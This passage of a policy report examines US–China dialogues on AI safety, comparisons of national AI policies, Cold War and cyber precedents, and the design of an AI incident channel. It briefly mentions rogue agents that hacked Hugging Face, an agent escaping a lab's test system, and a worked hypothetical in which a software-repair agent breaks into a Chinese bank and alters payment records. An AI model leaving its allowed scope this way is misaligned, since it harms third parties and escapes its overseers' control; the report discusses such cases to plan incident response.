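The participants considered compatible test methods more realistic in the near term than identical standards. They also found that the two countries use "safety" differently. The Chinese term 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, while Americans who speak of "AI security" mainly mean weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control.

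The same document recommends narrower export controls on chips and a joint technical group to clarify the licensing rules and create a way to remove companies from control lists. It does not make the AI proposals conditional on these changes. But American sceptics who fear that China will offer cooperation on AI safety in return for chips could point out that American participants agreed to a package containing both.

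The previous agreement, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published in March, covered chips, AI, electric and autonomous vehicles, and cross-border data. By October 2025 the participants had added proposals for more official contact. They said unofficial talks were "often" the only working venue for serious discussion, and they wanted a separate dialogue on the commercial use of AI. They also advised the governments to include more technical experts in their delegations. Asia Society saw the shortage of such experts as the weakness of the Geneva talks.

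### How ideas are meant to reach governments

The most direct way for participants to pass ideas to their governments is to brief officials. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and it planned to report back afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that he hoped the Chinese did the same. The former senior official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a Chinese intelligence report would deliver their ideas faster.

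Chinese participants may have more direct access to their government. The team that Tsinghua CISS listed in 2024 included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, and a director from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". On the second day of the IDAIS session in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement of the results.

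Participants can also take ideas with them into public office. China Focus gives the British example of Jade Leung, who moved from a research centre in Oxford to become chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Andrew Yao of IDAIS and Xue Lan of Tsinghua are among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutes, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from MIRI, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Xue spoke at a dinner during the twelfth Brookings–Tsinghua round, the month CnAISDA appeared.

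On the American side, by contrast, most of the best-known participants, including Kahl, Shanahan and Edelman, joined the dialogues after leaving government. They know how officials think and whom to call, but their contacts become less useful when those people leave government too. That may be a particular problem now that the Treasury leads on AI.

Deniability makes all these routes easier to use. Edelman compares the dialogues to a UN expert group on cybersecurity he took part in, whose conclusions governments could adopt in part or ignore. Deniability also makes the dialogues' influence hard to prove, because an official who borrows a proposal from an unofficial paper need not say so and may prefer to present it as the government's own.

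### Tracing the ideas

The strongest claim of influence concerns the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Brookings reported in April 2024 that the two teams had agreed on human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle seven months later. At the webinar, Kahl said the group was "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest, who funds the dialogue, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

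But the United States had adopted the principle in 2022, so Washington did not get the idea from the April 2024 text. The idea may even have passed from Washington into the text, since Kahl had served in the administration that made the American commitment. The glossary is also an unlikely cause, because it appeared less than three months before the summit, long after the official negotiations had begun.

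The dialogue could still have influenced Beijing, which accepted the principle much later. Chinese experts had already agreed to it in private, and some of them could have told officials that it was safe to accept. That is plausible, but no Chinese official has confirmed it, and so far there is no evidence that the experts persuaded anyone. In September 2024, China still declined to sign the Seoul document with its broader wording.

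A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the Woodside summit without unofficial dialogues. The participant said these had made officials comfortable enough with a complicated subject to recommend it to their leaders. This is a reasonable account of how such talks might help, but the participant is anonymous and has a stake in their success. Julian Gewirtz credits Biden's team with pushing to include AI, though both accounts could be true.

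Similar doubts apply to the Geneva talks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the talks, but gives no example of anything from the dialogue that the delegations used. Any preparation it provided did not prevent the confusion over the agenda that Hass, a member of the dialogue, later described.

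Publication dates can be misleading, as the incident channel shows. Xiao's essay in the Tsinghua report of June 2026 recommends stronger communication about major AI incidents. The report came out three months before the governments agreed on the channel, but Xiao wrote the essay before Trump's visit in May, and by 10 May an American official was already telling reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI. In 2024, Tsinghua CISS had also proposed crisis control and emergency response mechanisms for military AI. Hotlines between rival powers are an old idea, so the officials may not have needed either text to think of the channel.

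The proposal to exchange testing methods is a slightly better case. In October 2025, the National Committee's dialogue recommended talks on evaluating and testing models. In a speech to the committee, Bessent said he expected an exchange on that subject in November 2026. The committee had access to him, and someone could have given him the agreement. Still, his work on Mythos since the spring is enough to explain his interest in testing.

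Evidence from inside China points more clearly to some influence, though on domestic policy rather than the bilateral talks. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the presence of prominent Chinese scientists at international forums, including the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. Some of those forums were official, so the unofficial ones were not the only source of this influence. Carnegie traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who were already worried in the late 2010s, and to domestic priorities as well as international contacts.

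IDAIS has the best-documented contact with officials. Its scientists presented their red lines to Chinese officials in March 2024, and two of those red lines cover dangers that the official Framework 2.0 later warned of, AI that copies itself and AI that seeks power. But researchers had been writing about both dangers for years, so the officials could have learned of them elsewhere. Proving that the framework drew on the red lines would require a briefing note, an early draft that cites the IDAIS statement, or the recollection of an official who worked on the framework.

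Sometimes the experts clearly took their wording from the governments. Many of the American glossary's definitions come from Pentagon documents, and Li's entry on loss of control draws on Framework 2.0. Explaining existing policy to the other side, as the dialogue did here, may be its most dependable service, but it doesn't give governments new ideas.

### Doubts about the dialogues

Critics often object that the Chinese participants may not be independent of the state. China Focus notes, for example, that CnAISDA includes agencies with direct government ties. Unnamed team members make it even harder to know who is speaking.

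The usual reply is that the dialogues exist to gain access to the Chinese state. If Beijing approves what its experts say, then a principle they accept on paper is at least one that Beijing can tolerate. But readers cannot tell which statements had approval, and some had none. Lu, for example, insisted that he spoke only for himself. Chinese participants also disagree with one another in public, as they did over artificial general intelligence, which suggests that not all of them were repeating an approved position.

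Others doubt the Americans' influence. China Focus argues that the people who attend unofficial dialogues and the people who advise Congress on competition with China mostly move in separate professional circles, with different funders. It also says there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the US standards agency. It considers those definitions more precise than either government's and gives "frontier model" as an example. The American glossary has no entry for that term. China Focus recommends liaisons between the dialogues and both countries' standards bodies, as well as regular briefings for American policymakers, who could use the dialogues as a source of intelligence on Chinese thinking.

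The exchange of information may also be unequal. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the dialogue was "still waiting" for comparable Chinese ones. A Chinese team could learn American policy from public documents, but the Americans depended on what their counterparts chose to tell them. The Americans therefore have more reason to attend, though they also have less to check the answers against.

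Most of the evidence that the dialogues work comes from the participants, and their donors want the dialogues to succeed. Participants are more believable when they also report failures. Xiao admitted that political tension had limited the group's progress and that each new round of American sanctions made discussion harder. Hass said in the 2026 podcast that some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that he could be cynical about such talks but thought the subject too important not to try.

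A 2026 Chinese-language commentary from Tsinghua CISS suggests that more meetings would be of limited use. It notes that IDAIS and other unofficial groups have already discussed many of the technical questions about misuse, such as how to protect critical infrastructure from AI-driven cyberattacks. According to the commentary, the main obstacle is now political, and the governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the summit in Shenzhen.

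## What comparisons of policy documents show

The experts in the unofficial dialogues write their texts together. Some researchers instead look for common ground by comparing the AI laws, plans and company policies that each country has published separately. The researchers don't need access to meetings, and anyone who reads both languages can check their work.

### Where the documents overlap

An early example, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), collects quotations from American, Chinese and joint statements. The joint statements include the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed at a British summit in 2023, and a call by the IDAIS scientists for leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Such a collection shows that some people in each country take a danger seriously, but not how common their view is.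 It also puts a declaration by governments next to a call by scientists, who have no power to commit anyone to it.

Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, is more systematic. They analysed more than 40 government policies and company governance documents from the two countries in the original languages, using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They looked at which risks the documents discuss, such as poor reliability or too little transparency for users, and at approaches to governing AI, such as setting up new institutions. They then excluded topics that were too sensitive or too closely linked to existing tensions.

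The 2025 version of the study found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the need to involve many kinds of stakeholders, and the use of AI to improve safety. These subjects are fairly uncontroversial, partly because the researchers had removed the more contentious ones. The two countries do not necessarily disagree about topics missing from the researchers' recommendations.

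They also found that American laboratories defined "dangerous capabilities" and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it. Such comparisons can go out of date within months. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which summarises this finding, adds that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests had since moved closer to American ones.

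Camp and Bachman, in their April 2025 paper for Sandia, give more attention to disagreement. They find Chinese policy papers from 2019 to 2024 "remarkably consistent" on three points: the United Nations should be the main place for governing AI, developing countries should have a larger say, and international rules must respect each country's own values and policies. American policy changed with the president. Because they found so many obstacles, they mostly recommend formats for talks. They suggest bringing more technical experts into unofficial dialogues, with a key role for the US national laboratories, including Sandia, where Camp and Bachman work. If talks with China prove impossible, they would turn to Britain and Japan.

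### What rivals could safely share

Two countries may both want to discuss a subject and still be unable to work on it together without giving something away. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine this problem. They ask four questions about any joint work on AI safety:

- Could it make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways?
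- Could it improve a rival's AI more than one's own?
- Could it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
- Could it give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas. Verification means ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre. Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as those for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is shared computing power or software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

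| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Other sensitive information | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

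On these ratings, verification and protocols look easier than infrastructure and evaluations, though Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against the harder two.

The ratings are expert judgments, and all 22 authors worked at Western institutions. A Chinese security official might well rate the risk of allowing foreign inspectors into a data centre as higher than moderate. The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation in each area. Protocols score well because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows, which may also limit how much either side would learn from them.

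*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international exchange among scientists, cites this work and compares AI safety with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. It lists "certain" verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest. This is more encouraging for evaluations than the ratings are, but the word "certain" means the same caution may still apply.

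### An example: a shared test for hacking ability

Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices on testing models before release. If American and Chinese testers went further and developed a shared test of whether a model can break into computer networks, they would need practice networks for the model to attack, a way to score the attempts, and instructions for getting the model's best performance.

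A test of offensive hacking would have little direct effect on AI capabilities, because it measures an ability without adding to it. But developers like to improve their scores on difficult tests, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that such a test could also help train a model to hack. A developer could let the model attempt the tasks thousands of times and use the testers' scoring system to reward each success.

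A rival would benefit mainly from the instructions. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which developers later built into some products. If American testers shared a better technique, Chinese companies could immediately use it in their own models. American companies could do the same with Chinese techniques, but the side with the better techniques has more to lose by sharing.

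The largest problem for this test is that it could reveal other sensitive information. Realistic practice networks might contain software flaws that only one government knows about, or resemble a real power company's system. Even the choice of tasks would show which attacks a government worries about. A test for false or biased answers would carry much less of this risk.

The opportunity to do harm depends on how closely the two sides work together. There is little if they only exchange documents. If Chinese testers run the test on an unreleased American model, they need access to the model and the computers it runs on, and could tamper with either. Bucknall and colleagues think a partner would be unlikely to do this completely undetected.

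| What the two sides share | What could leak |
|---|---|
| Rules for reporting results, such as how many attempts the model had | Very little |
| Ways to check whether a model saw the test questions during training | Very little |
| General testing software, without the hacking tasks | Little |
| Instructions for drawing out a model's full ability | Techniques that improve the other side's models |
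| The hacking tasks and their solutions | Training material, unknown software flaws, a government's worries |
| Scores of unreleased models | How advanced each side's best models are |
| Access to an unreleased model | The model's abilities and weaknesses, and possibly control over it |

If the two sides stopped after the first three rows, they could still learn something useful, and neither would have to reveal its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data or chip designs. For example, an American official who reads that a Chinese model failed a hacking test would want to know whether the testers gave it one attempt or a hundred, and whether it could use ordinary hacking tools. If common reporting rules required those details, the official could judge the result without seeing the tasks.

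However, the safest material to share is also the least relevant to the governments' main concerns. Washington is more concerned about hacking and biological weapons than about biased answers. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can run a test while keeping the test's contents private, which may solve part of this problem. But each side would then need a way to verify that the environment can be trusted.

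### How the topics of 2026 compare

Neither government's September list includes transparency for users or reliability, which are among the subjects where American and Chinese policy documents overlap most. Mythos and the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face probably influenced the agenda more than any similarity between the documents.

Warning each other about incidents fits the studies' findings best, because it falls under protocols, the area with the lowest risk on all four questions. But Bucknall and colleagues say such a protocol would have to define an incident and specify how serious it must be, what information to pass on and to whom. The September texts include none of these details. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents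 and cyberattacks by non-state actors, so these are the incidents most likely to be covered.

A government can also only pass on what it hears about. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a mostly Chinese writing group with foreign contributors, used public information to rate the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study would miss secret arrangements, but most reports of problems would have to come from companies, which need to know the rules.

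The World Internet Conference report defines an incident as an event that causes harm, such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. By that definition, an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory's test system and was caught within the hour would be only a near miss, although the other government would want to hear about it.

Testing before release belongs to the harder area of evaluations. The two countries' documents on it both suggest an interest in knowing what models can do, but they take different approaches. The American order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Brookings notes that the order does not directly mention testing and that it gives leading roles to the Treasury and two security agencies. In July, a Chinese research academy under the industry ministry launched an initiative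 inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks.

Misuse by non-state actors appears in the joint statements of 2023 and 2024, and a 2026 article from Tsinghua CISS lists it first among three types of risk that the new dialogue could discuss. Bucknall and colleagues treat cross-border crime as a reason for rivals to cooperate, but they do not rate it separately because their paper is about technical research. The difficulty would depend on the form of cooperation. Police could exchange suspects' names without revealing anything about AI models, but a joint study of how terrorists might use a model to make a pathogen would run into the same problems as the hacking test.

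These studies are least helpful on human control. The phrase, or something close to it, is easy to find in both countries' policies. China's 2019 principles called for AI to be "secure/safe and controllable". But the dispute in 2026 is over whether Xi accepted a limit on military AI. The World Internet Conference report excludes military uses, and Siddiqui and colleagues set sensitive topics aside.

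### When the same word means different things

The main weakness of these comparisons is that similar wording is poor evidence of similar priorities. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure this problem by examining which words appear near "safety" in official texts from the United States, China and the European Union between 2023 and 2025.

The researchers moved a 15-word window along each text, counted how often two terms appeared in it together, and scored the result against chance. Suppose "safety" appears in 10 per cent of the windows and "robustness" in 5 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in about 0.5 per cent. If they appear together in 2 per cent, that is four times as many, and the score is ln 4 divided by −ln 0.02, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as chance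 would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

In the American texts, the closest neighbours of "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), which are engineering terms. In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of 安全 (*anquan*) was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments are regulating different things under the same name. For example, if a chatbot spread a false rumour that led to street protests, a Chinese official might call it a serious safety incident, while an American official might not consider it an AI safety issue.

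The difference is probably smaller than they suggest. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so it appears near words that an English text would place around "security". The word's second-closest neighbour in the Chinese texts was "testing", at 0.23, almost level with "stability", which is encouraging for talks about testing. The American texts include Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has revoked, so they are a doubtful guide to what Bessent's team means by safety.

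Wording also reveals little about whether a government would accept an obligation. The main American framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, whereas China requires companies to register their generative AI services. Documents from both systems can recommend "evaluation" without either government intending to let the other check the results. China's papers call for international rules and, often in the same sentence, for respect for each country's own practices, which would let Beijing endorse a rule and still apply it however it liked. Even a sincere promise can fail because of the gap between expertise and authority, which in Asia Society's view leaves the leaders with "a channel rather than a process".

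Comparing policy documents could have led someone to wrongly predict an agreement between the United States and China on military AI in 2023. That year the United States proposed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 55 countries endorsed. China did not sign, although its delegates used very similar language, saying that major powers should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to such technology. Camp and Bachman suspect that China did not want to limit its military options. China accepted one sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima a year later, after long private negotiations.

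## What earlier talks and hotlines show

Rival governments have discussed dangerous technologies before, and enough time has passed to ask whether those talks helped. Four cases are relevant to talks on AI: the Pugwash conferences of scientists, a private agreement to monitor nuclear tests, the US–China commitment on cyber theft, and crisis hotlines between governments.

### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

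In 1957 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The meeting began a series of conferences that still continues. Supporters of unofficial talks often credit the conferences with helping to bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each superpower to two systems for shooting down incoming missiles.

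American scientists had two objections to such defences. If one country could shoot down missiles, its rival would build more of them. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous, because they work better against the few missiles that survive a first strike than against a full attack. Each side would therefore have a reason to strike first.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists picked up these ideas at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it, then passed them to Soviet leaders. Rani tests each step of this argument in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* and finds good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case. After informal meetings later that year he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who met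 him before and after. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* names two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then helped persuade their government.

The scientists had access to Soviet leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev, but hardly any record of their advice survives. Soviet leaders noticed when a scientist and a military official from their own delegation disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. They later used the American argument, though perhaps only because they knew Washington would like it.

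The leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control success, and if they already believed that missile defences would not work, they gave up little by signing. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gives Washington a larger role, since the US government based its negotiating position on the experts' ideas. Soviet officials could therefore have heard those ideas in the official talks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival at once, so a signature does not prove that a leader accepted the scientists' reasoning.

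According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash directly. Chinese officials have not yet credited the unofficial AI dialogues in this way.

Some Chinese members of those dialogues have access to their government, as the Soviet scientists did. But in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere besides Pugwash to discuss security. American and Chinese AI researchers can read each other's papers and have several dialogues to choose from, so any one dialogue probably adds less than Pugwash did. Pugwash also seems to have passed on an existing idea to leaders who were already inclined to accept it. This suggests that unofficial talks are more likely to help with something both governments partly want, such as an incident channel, than with a limit that one of them opposes.

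### Monitoring nuclear tests in 1986

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but President Ronald Reagan had no interest in joining him. American opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviet Union could cheat. Some claimed that testing in a huge, deep cavern could make an explosion's seismic signal 300 times weaker.

*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how a private group tried to answer this objection. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run seismic stations near both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. According to NRDC's *Nuclear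 Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the plan was to put three stations around each country's main test site to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban.

The American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. That day, according to the Soviet document *On building seismic stations* (1986), the leadership told the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement. The instruments could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, which makes it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In 1979 a Norwegian station had used these higher frequencies to detect a Soviet test of only half a kiloton while waves from a distant earthquake were arriving.

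The project let scientists set off chemical explosions near the test sites and measure how well the rock carried the waves. It did not show that the Soviet Union would let foreigners monitor its weapons tests. The Soviets were not testing when the Americans arrived, and Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could monitor later tests. When a Soviet test was due in February 1987, the Americans switched off their equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*.

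The clearest effect was in the US Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Winning enough support in the Senate took another six years, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in 1992. Von Hippel and his co-authors say Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House, but all three took part in these contacts, and the end of the Cold War must also have changed votes in the Senate.

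*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista 1995) finds that supporters of disarmament working across borders had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on testing. After 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, they became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted. Power in China is also highly centralised, so one adviser whom Xi trusts might matter more than many public supporters, though foreigners may find it hard to identify that adviser.

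A private organisation could try out a way of checking AI systems before governments are ready to agree on one, much as NRDC did for nuclear tests. The technical problem is harder, because distant instruments can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion but not a model's ability to break into computers.

### The cyber commitment of 2015

The closest precedent is a promise Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015. They said their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help others to do so. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces.

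The best-known measurements come from the American security company FireEye. In FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), it reports 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests, between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were into American networks. CFR's *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* give some of FireEye's monthly figures:

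| Month | Intrusions | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | FireEye publicly blames a Chinese military unit for years of hacking |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | One month before the United States indicts five Chinese officers |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the commitment |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the commitment |

About half of the fall from the April 2014 figure had therefore happened by July 2015. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, which it treats as one event among several. The others include Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own ends, public exposure of the hackers, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. A further drop just before Xi's visit may have been meant to avoid embarrassment.

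American officials preferred to credit American pressure. John Carlin, then an assistant attorney general, compared the government's approach to a giant "No trespassing" sign, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The article also reports a theory that commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi gave up little by renouncing it. The timing does not settle the dispute. Attacks began to fall a year before the agreement, so it can't have caused the initial drop, but it may have helped keep attacks low afterwards. The threat of sanctions probably helped produce the agreement.

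It is also unclear what the numbers measure. FireEye could see that hackers had entered a network, but often not whether they took anything or gave it to a Chinese company, so a FireEye analyst in Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) declined to call the remaining intrusions economic espionage. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, one group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, which either a Chinese manufacturer or the Chinese navy could use. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) adds that the hackers may simply have become harder to detect.

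Judgments of China's compliance have varied. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. Ten years later, CNAS cited the deal as an example of Beijing's poor record.

Still, private companies were able to keep count, and an article in Lawfare argues that their figures gave both governments evidence of good faith, which can itself encourage them to comply. AI companies and their security contractors could likewise count AI incidents. But a promise that depends on the purpose of an act, as the 2015 one did, will be hard to check even with accurate counts.

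### Crisis lines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It carried text instead of speech, which reduced the risk of a hasty answer or a bad translation. Operators tested it constantly. During the Middle East war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft near the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

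In 1971 the two countries added an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, and before certain missile launches. These arrangements specified in advance what each side had to report, though no one can show that they prevented a war.

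The US–China hotlines have a worse record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, reports that China did not answer American calls after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two militaries later set up a telephone link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing was refusing to talk in order to express its displeasure, so better communications equipment would not have helped.

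Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give a more hopeful example: the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled even these talks in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

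### What an AI incident channel needs

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to establish an incident channel but published no procedures for it. Experience with older hotlines suggests it would need five things.

Officials on duty need a definition of an incident so they know what to report. Elmgren and Koh propose defining it as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website in the other country could be enough, while Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental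 cyberattack that closes a hospital.

A low reporting threshold would produce many trivial messages, while a high one might delay a warning until the damage was done. One solution is to use routine notices for near misses and urgent ones for actual harm. The governments also need companies to report incidents to them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the European Union had made such reports mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025, though some American states have since passed rules of their own. China's standards body has also sorted incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and ranked their severity, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

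For the named contact on each side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by CAISI, and China's Foreign Ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who understand the technology. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar arrangement for nuclear notifications, but the Treasury negotiated the AI channel and might not want to hand it over. The agencies chosen need staff on duty day and night, since it is evening in Washington when Chinese offices open. They also need a quick way to reach their country's leader. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

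A crisis channel needs a way to authenticate messages, because a forged warning could start the crisis that the channel is supposed to prevent, and AI has made it easy to imitate an official's voice. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used coded text, and each government gave the other the material needed to decode its messages. A modern channel could use digital signatures, and the two sides could exchange and check the keys in person. The recipient could then confirm an urgent message over a separate line. Authentication proves only who sent a message, and the contents may still be wrong or dishonest.

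The 48 hours' notice for a military call is far too slow for software that can spread in minutes. Rules written for regulators are slower still. The EU's code of practice gives companies 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). *Incident reporting*, a proposal for the United States and China, would allow 48 hours. That might suit a full report, but the first message needs to go out within an hour or so, even if it says only that something is wrong and the cause is unknown. A rule on timing should also set a deadline for acknowledging the message, so the sender doesn't have to guess what silence means.

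The US–China hotlines have failed because the governments lacked a reason to answer. Elmgren and Koh want a US–China AI channel to handle only technical facts, leaving blame and wider disputes to other talks. They also want both sides to use it for routine exchanges, so that answering does not look like a political concession. Above all, both governments must expect to benefit. A country attacked by an AI system wants to know how to stop the attack, and the country the system came from wants to explain before anyone retaliates.

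They would also make the channel voluntary, which makes it easier to accept but allows a government to stay silent about an embarrassing accident. Triolo adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A detailed warning about a security flaw, for example, could show the other side how to exploit it.

### A worked case: an agent in a bank

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to report any AI incident that stops a critical service for more than an hour. An American company sells an AI agent that finds and repairs software faults. The agent leaves a customer's network, enters the network of a large Chinese bank and begins changing the bank's payment records.

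| Time in China | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The bank's payments stop | |
| 9:30 | Engineers trace the intrusion to an American data centre and tell the Cyberspace Administration | A rule that makes the bank report |
| 10:00 | A Chinese duty officer sends the addresses and times, and asks whether Washington knows the source | An agreed definition and a named contact |
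| 10:10 | An American officer checks the signature, confirms by a second line and acknowledges the message | Authentication and night staff |
| 10:30 | CAISI calls the data centre's operator, who identifies the AI company | Current contacts in industry |
| 12:00 | The company stops the agent and explains how to find any remaining copies | A company willing and able to act quickly |
| Next day | Washington sends a fuller written account | A deadline for the follow-up |

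In this case the injured country sends the first message, because the American government does not yet know that anything has happened. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as admissions. Without it, Chinese officials who saw an attack on their banking system from American computers might order a counterattack before the company had noticed its mistake.

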